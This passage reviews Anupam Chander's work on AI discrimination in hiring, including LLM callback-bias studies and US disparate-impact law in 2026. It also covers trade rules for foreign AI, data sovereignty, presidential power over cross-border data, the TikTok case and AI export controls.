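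Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment with fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and made four pairs of candidates for each posting. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively white or distinctively Black. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate in the 24,024 pairs. The table shows some of the results. A positive number means white names got more callbacks.

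| Model | Released | White rate minus Black rate, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | November 2024 | −0.16 (not statistically significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | −0.14 (not statistically significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favored white names. Every later model either favored Black names or had no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

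Chander was wrong that a program would not react to names, but his broader comparison with human beings holds up better. A field experiment at 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points in favor of white names, and only two models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, had a larger gap in either direction. The comparison is rough, because a gap of a given size matters more where callbacks are rare. Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias and then came closer to neutrality. If they are right, developers can deliberately correct viral discrimination, as Chander hoped, but they can also overcorrect and disadvantage somebody else.

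The results also show a weakness in the four-fifths rule. A gap of 2.12 percentage points fails the test only if the favored group's callback rate is below 10.6%. At a rate of 30%, the ratio would be 0.93, well above the 0.8 threshold. Yet with 100,000 applicants in each group, the tool would reject 2,120 more Black applicants than white applicants with the same qualifications.

Other studies found less consistent effects. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared scores for résumés with racially distinctive names to scores for the same résumés without names. One Gemini model gave an underqualified résumé a lower score when it had a name associated with any of the three racial groups tested, while a Claude model gave two stronger résumés higher scores for all three groups. A ChatGPT model raised its score for an underqualified résumé only when the name was Black-sounding. In some of these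 cases, the presence of a name seems to have affected the score more than the race it suggested.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, looked at an earlier step in hiring. They had four models write nearly one million résumé summaries, changing only the names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly with the name, mostly in the extreme cases. When a language model then made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, this variation made the decisions less stable in both directions, rather than consistently hurting one group. An audit that compares group averages could miss this because errors for and against each group cancel out.

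Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein are more optimistic than Chander about finding discrimination. In "Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" (2018), they argued that algorithms can make it much easier to detect, provided that the law requires companies to keep the training data and other components for inspection. Gao and colleagues' work supports this, since nobody could test a human manager on 24,024 matched pairs and get honest answers. But outsiders can run such a test only on a model they can access. An employer's own screening system, with its own instructions and applicants, remains as closed as Pasquale feared unless the employer or a court grants access.

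### Whether the remedy is itself discrimination

A company that finds a disparity can fix it only if the law allows. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection limits when governments can classify people by race, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against workers of any race. Chief Justice John Roberts has argued that the way to end racial discrimination is to stop discriminating by race. Chander quoted that view and rejected it because he thought an algorithm blind to race would keep reproducing the discrimination already in its data.

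The fullest recent statement of the objection is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that interprets the law for the executive branch. It argues that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers who fear disparate-impact lawsuits will adjust their decisions by race until their hiring numbers seem unlikely to lead to one. The opinion concludes that a government that creates this pressure is discriminating indirectly.

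Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated, since it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. By that standard, the second version of the invented hiring program would be intentional discrimination. The opinion offers weaker support for this step than for the rest. It cites a 2026 voting-rights decision and a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case.

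Kim had answered much of this in 2022. She argues that scholars who defend race-aware algorithms as lawful affirmative action concede too much, because they assume that such algorithms discriminate against white people and need a special excuse. Courts do not treat every race-conscious act as discrimination. In one case, a man lost a job to a woman after the employer had advertised nationally to attract a more diverse pool. A federal appeals court held that having to compete with a larger number of qualified people was not a legal harm.

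Her other argument is based on how engineers build models. Someone must decide what counts as a good employee, which data to use and how to handle missing entries, and even a different random sample of training data can change who gets selected. Several models may be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people, so there is no single correct ranking. The six white applicants in the invented example were ahead only under a version that used zip codes, so they cannot easily claim to have earned an interview and then lost it.

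This is convincing if zip codes don't predict job performance. It is weaker if they do, because dropping them then makes the predictions less accurate in order to change the racial result. Giving the program each applicant's race when it makes its decision is riskier still. Kim thinks some uses of that kind are defensible but legally uncertain, and that courts would probably reject certain other strategies. Chander's label, "affirmative action", is unhelpful here because it encourages courts to apply the much stricter tests they reserve for racial preferences. He used the term in its broadest sense, and most of his examples, such as leaving out addresses or hiding photos, fall on the safer side of Kim's line.

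### US law in late 2026

*United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), both Supreme Court decisions, still allow employers to adopt limited voluntary affirmative action plans. In *Weber*, a company with almost no Black skilled workers reserved half the places in a training program for Black employees until their share of skilled jobs roughly matched their share of the local workforce. The Court approved the plan because it was temporary, did not bar white workers from advancing and aimed to undo segregation. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer may respond that the practice is job-related and necessary, but the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

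The Trump administration has largely turned against both doctrines. The June 2026 opinion concludes that disparate-impact liability is constitutional only as a way to identify probable intentional discrimination, and that an employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The Justice Department says the opinion helps implement a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability. Under this reading, plaintiffs could rarely win a case against an algorithm by showing only the unequal outputs that Chander wanted people to look for.

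The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, soon took similar steps. On June 29 it voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action (EEOC, 2026). Chander had cited those guidelines as a model of a remedy that does not depend on finding the exact source of discrimination. In October the commission also withdrew its 2012 guidance on how employers use criminal records, according to the EEOC. It is close to dropping the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

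Data collection is also at risk. In July the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports, filed since 1966, in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by race, sex and type of job (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The proposal resembles the California measure that Chander criticized in 2003. It is not yet final, and it would not stop companies from keeping their own figures.

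None of this repeals the statute. The Justice Department's opinion leaves private lawsuits and state disparate-impact law in place, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC's vote did not overturn *Weber* or *Johnson*, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026). In June, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software is common among large employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, which is close to what Chander proposed. Gao and colleagues cite both the Workday ruling and the New York City requirement as reasons to audit such systems.

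The Supreme Court has agreed to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a dispute over school admissions, and its ruling could affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. Meanwhile, it has become harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing their hiring tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). A company that tests may produce evidence for a disparate-impact suit, and if it then changes the tool, rejected applicants from another group may sue for disparate treatment. Chander foresaw part of this problem in 2017 and urged that the law treat efforts to find and reduce discrimination as evidence in a company's favor.

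## AI, data and national security across borders

### Trade rules for foreign AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, a chapter of Mira Burri's collection *Big Data and Global Trade Law* (2021), Chander asked how far a country may regulate AI supplied by a foreign company. He wanted governments to insist on "locally responsible AI", which applies glocalization to machines. France, for example, could require Facebook's software, like its staff, to follow French hate-speech law when handling posts meant for France.

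Chander was also wary of foreign AI in particular, because a system that learned from one country's data makes mistakes in another. He called this "AI's Kangaroo Problem". Volvo's system for detecting large animals at first failed to recognize kangaroos because of the way they jump, and the company had to train it on film of them. Customers cannot easily discover such mistakes, since each sees only a few decisions and the company has an incentive to praise its product.

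The main treaty on the subject is the 1994 General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which Antigua had used in its gambling case. It does not mention AI, but Chander argued that it applies because it covers any government measure "affecting trade in services", whatever technology the supplier uses. In a dispute over audiovisual products, the WTO's Appellate Body had held that China's commitments covered electronic distribution, even if nobody could have distributed recordings that way when China joined the WTO.

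Chander argued that regulators of services routinely look at methods. He was answering a possible objection that AI is only a method of making decisions, while trade law is concerned with the product. Regulators license accountants and engineers, for example, because a customer can rarely judge their work by looking at it.

He then worked through an invented case. A country bans insurers from automating decisions on coverage. Local insurers rely on human staff, while foreign insurers with offices in the country tend to use AI, so the ban mostly burdens the foreign insurers. The country has promised foreign insurers "market access", which rules out limits on the number of suppliers, and "national treatment", which rules out treating them worse than local firms. A foreign insurer cannot bring a WTO case itself, but its government can, and could argue that the ban is a quota of zero. It could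 also argue that the ban favors local firms. A tribunal would then have to decide whether insurance with AI and insurance without it are "like" services, mainly by asking whether they compete.

If either argument succeeded, the country would invoke the treaty's exceptions for public morals and public order. It might argue that having a machine refuse an insurance claim is an affront to human dignity. It would have to show that the ban was necessary, and its opponent would point to Germany, which allows automated insurance decisions but requires insurers to offer human review of any refusal. A rule like Germany's would be easier to defend than a ban on the software. Chander did not predict who would win, and said that the answer under existing rules is unclear.

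The outcome also depends on which markets a country has promised to open. At least 77 countries had made that promise for "data processing services". An app that checks a photograph of a skin lesion for cancer processes data, but Chander thought a tribunal would probably class it as a health service, so a country that had made promises only about data processing could still keep it out.

Trade law therefore leaves governments considerable room to act, and in practice they have more than the text suggests. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019. After that, a government that lost a case could stall by appealing to a body unable to hear it.

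### Source code and inspection

Newer trade agreements contain a rule that affects AI oversight more directly. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of letting the software into their markets. Companies wanted the rule because a government could pass their trade secrets to local competitors. But the rule also hinders regulators who want to examine a credit-scoring or hiring program before anyone uses it.

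The agreement has an exception for a specific investigation, inspection or court case, if the authorities keep the code confidential. This helps a regulator who already suspects a problem, but it is less clearly useful for routine checks on every product, which may be the only way to find a problem that no customer can see.

Chander's chapter does not discuss these clauses, but they look less harmful if, as he argued in 2017, inspectors learn more from inputs and outputs than from code. A ban on demanding source code does not by its terms prevent a regulator from asking for test results by race and sex. The ban does more harm when a regulator has found a disparity and needs to know what caused it. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code rule in WTO negotiations, saying it wanted room to regulate technology at home.

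### Data sovereignty and copied rules

Inspection is one form of the broader control that states claim as data sovereignty. Chander and Haochen Sun examined this control in an article, "Sovereignty 2.0" (2022), and an edited book, *Data Sovereignty* (2023). They considered the debate over whether governments may regulate the internet settled, since all of them do, and asked how governments should do it. They argued that sovereignty over the internet is both necessary and dangerous to democracy. A parliament needs power over foreign platforms to protect its citizens from them, but a government can use the same power to watch and silence those citizens. They therefore wanted legislators to build in checks from the start. This position is more sympathetic to governments than that of "Data Nationalism" (2015), although the main concern is the same.

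Chander (2023), in *When the Digital Services Act Goes Global*, applied this fear to the European Union's widely admired Digital Services Act of 2022, which governs, among other things, how online platforms handle illegal content and explain their decisions to users. Chander expected other governments to borrow the law, as they have borrowed other European laws, and proposed a "Putin Test" of what an authoritarian leader would do with the same powers. He concluded that such a leader could use several of the Act's mechanisms against critics. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *When the Digital Services Act Goes Global* (2024), he wrote that many of the rules "can be weaponized by activist politicians".

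The Act's "trusted flaggers" show how this could happen. National regulators choose these organizations, and platforms must handle their complaints about illegal content first. A ruler could give the status to his supporters, who would then report the opposition's posts under a law against insulting the state. European courts could stop this in Europe, but they have no power over countries elsewhere that copy the Act.

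The Act may also help people outside Europe. In Stanford Law School's *The EU's new Digital Services Act and the Rest of the World*, Daphne Keller expected real benefits for users elsewhere, because platforms would adopt worldwide some of the systems they built for Europe, such as clearer speech policies. Companies would do this by choice, so no other government would need to copy the law. The Putin Test is a very strict standard for deciding whether to copy it, since most useful state powers, including the power to tax, would fail. The test is better for showing which safeguards a law needs than for deciding whether to have the law.

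### Presidential power over data

Chander had a similar worry about the United States. In *The President's Authority Over Cross-Border Data Flows*, Chander and Schwartz (2024) described a "surprising expansion" of the president's power to control goods and services because of the information they carry. This power comes from national security laws aimed at foreign spying and propaganda. They thought Americans should worry about foreign access to data, but also about unchecked executive control of information services, which threatens free expression and due process.

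Chander returned to these laws in "The National Security Internet". The table gives the main American powers he discussed.

| Power | What it allows | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency economic powers | The president bans dealings with a foreign company after declaring an emergency | August 2020 order against TikTok, which courts blocked |
| Foreign investment review | The government blocks or reverses a foreign purchase | Forced sale of the dating app Grindr by its Chinese owner |
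| Export controls | The Commerce Department requires a license to send technology abroad | January 2025 rule on advanced AI models |
| The 2024 TikTok law | The president can force the sale or ban of other popular apps under a foreign adversary's control | TikTok, which the law names |

Chander argues that governments have moved beyond data localization to what he calls "data localization squared", which requires data to stay on local servers owned by local companies. The aim is "immunity from foreign jurisdiction", so that no foreign government can order the company to hand the data over. France requires this of companies that supply cloud computing to government agencies and vital services. China has told state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027. The United States has set aside nearly $5 billion to help telephone and internet companies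 remove equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE.

Chander's main objection is that foreign spies can get into American networks and obtain personal data without owning an American business. Hackers stole the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, and Russian intelligence entered several federal departments through software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. Foreign governments can also buy personal data from brokers. After hackers often linked to China broke into American telephone networks in 2024, the US government stepped up its efforts to remove Chinese equipment, although the hackers seem to have exploited weaknesses in products from two American companies, Cisco and Fortinet.

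The restrictions can also cause problems. The Interior Department limited its use of Chinese drones, and government auditors found in 2024 that two of its agencies no longer had enough drones for their work on wildfires. They sometimes used helicopters instead, which can cost more and be more dangerous. It is also hard to decide how far the restrictions should go. An American law firm advised a Dutch ministry worried about US spying not to let American citizens work with the data. Chander pointed out that the same reasoning leads to vetting shareholders, suppliers and the suppliers' own staff.

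These examples show that restricting foreign companies is not enough to keep data safe. Restrictions may still be useful, since a country can sensibly close one route to its data while others stay open, especially if that route is easy to use and hard to detect. The TikTok case depended largely on whether ownership was such a route.

### The TikTok case

In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app's American operations by January 19, 2025. Otherwise, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving it.

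The government's case is strongest if it does not depend on proving that TikTok has already done something wrong. The app had 170 million American users and collected a lot of data about them. ByteDance developed its recommendation algorithm in China, where the law requires companies to assist with intelligence work. A Chinese official could secretly demand the data, and ByteDance would have little ability to refuse. ByteDance could also quietly promote or bury videos about a subject such as Taiwan, and users would struggle to notice because they cannot see what the algorithm leaves out. Proof might emerge only during a crisis, when it would be too late. U.S. officials negotiated safeguards with ByteDance in 2021 and 2022 but decided that these would not reduce the risk enough. A sale would also, in principle, let Americans keep the app and everything on it.

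Chander led two briefs on the other side, from scholars who were not parties to the case. The second, First Amendment and Internet Law Professors (2024), was filed with the Supreme Court in December 2024 and argued that the law punished TikTok for views it might spread. The 30 signatories included Sunder and Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of Berkeley's law school. They noted that the government feared pro-Chinese messages in particular, and that in 1965 the Court had struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. They wanted the Court to apply strict scrutiny, its most demanding test, under which the government must show a compelling need and use the least restrictive means. They said the government had produced no "specific intelligence" that China had used TikTok in the ways the government feared, and that it could have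 chosen disclosure rules or the negotiated safeguards instead. They also objected that the president would have to approve any buyer and so would help choose who controlled TikTok's editorial decisions.

The Supreme Court ruled 9–0 against TikTok on January 17, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. In its unsigned opinion, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It then used a less strict test because it considered keeping Americans' data from China unrelated to what people say on TikTok. The Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its ruling, which rested on TikTok's size and China's ability to control it.

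This was a clear defeat for the professors. But the Court upheld the law because of data collection, and avoided the government argument the professors had attacked most, that Congress may force a sale to stop foreign propaganda. The opinion therefore gives a future government little support for banning a foreign app for its messages alone.

The app went dark but came back almost at once, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). On January 20, his first day back in office, President Trump moved to delay enforcement (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days if a sale was making progress, but Trump kept postponing enforcement throughout 2025. He approved a deal in September that closed in January 2026. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the new American company, below the law's limit, and the software company Oracle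 was among the new investors. Chander cited a *Forbes* article that likened the deal to the safeguards the Biden administration had rejected.

These events support Chander's warning about presidential power better than they support the claim that the law was unconstitutional. A platform with 170 million American users stayed open for a year because the president chose not to enforce a statute, and he then approved its new owners. Chander had warned that such choices invite "pay-to-play" arrangements, in which politically connected companies do well. The opportunity for such arrangements existed, though these events do not show that anyone bought a favor.

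He found a related danger in the safeguards. The draft agreement would have given US agencies the power to approve the board of TikTok's new data company, inspect its premises with little or no notice and demand changes to the app's code. ByteDance tried to add a term to stop the government from demanding changes to the algorithm merely because it disliked what the algorithm recommended. Chander observed that a Chinese-owned company was thus bargaining with the US government for Americans' civil liberties.

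### Privacy laws and a treaty on spying

Chander accepts that foreign surveillance is a real threat and proposes to reduce it with a general privacy law. The law would limit how much data companies collect and what brokers may sell, leaving less for anyone to steal or buy. Foreign companies could still operate if they obeyed it. This is his most practical proposal, because a country can adopt it alone and it also works against criminals.

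He also wants governments to restrain their own spying. A 2022 American executive order already requires electronic surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, and it created a tribunal to review complaints from people in approved foreign countries. Chander would write those limits into Section 702, the law that lets US agencies target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. He also proposes a treaty against mass spying on other countries' ordinary citizens, with a right for individuals to challenge violations. He concedes that many will find this fanciful. His best precedent is a 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping to curb hacking, after which Chinese attacks on American companies reportedly fell sharply. In 2018 an American official accused China of breaking the agreement, though he agreed that attacks had dropped. Outsiders can sometimes trace a hack, but it would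 be much harder for them to detect a secret order from a government to a company in its own territory, which is the danger the TikTok law addressed.

### AI exports

"The National Security Internet" also contains Chander's most recent detailed discussion of AI policy, which concerns a rule the Biden administration issued in its last week. The rule divided countries into three groups for access to advanced American chips and AI models. Eighteen allies, including Germany and Japan, had almost unrestricted access. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China, had practically none. The rest, including Switzerland, Israel and most of the European Union, needed licenses or faced caps. The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, unless the developer had published them. Even permitted transfers had to go to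 a facility whose ultimate parent company was headquartered in an acceptable country.

Chander saw this as another case of immunity from foreign jurisdiction, this time applied to AI. He quoted John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who warned that the restrictions would push countries in the middle group towards Chinese technology. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had stifled innovation and harmed relations with other countries.

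His argument applies less well to AI models than to personal data. The TikTok law was meant to protect Americans from data collection, which a good privacy law would help with. Export controls on models are meant to keep a powerful tool away from rivals, which neither a privacy law nor a treaty on spying would do. A critic of these controls needs a separate argument, either that they fail, as Villasenor warns, or that the capabilities are not dangerous enough to justify them.

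Chander has written little about catastrophic risks from AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes its developers' control. His work on AI deals with discrimination, unsafe products, surveillance, speech and trade.
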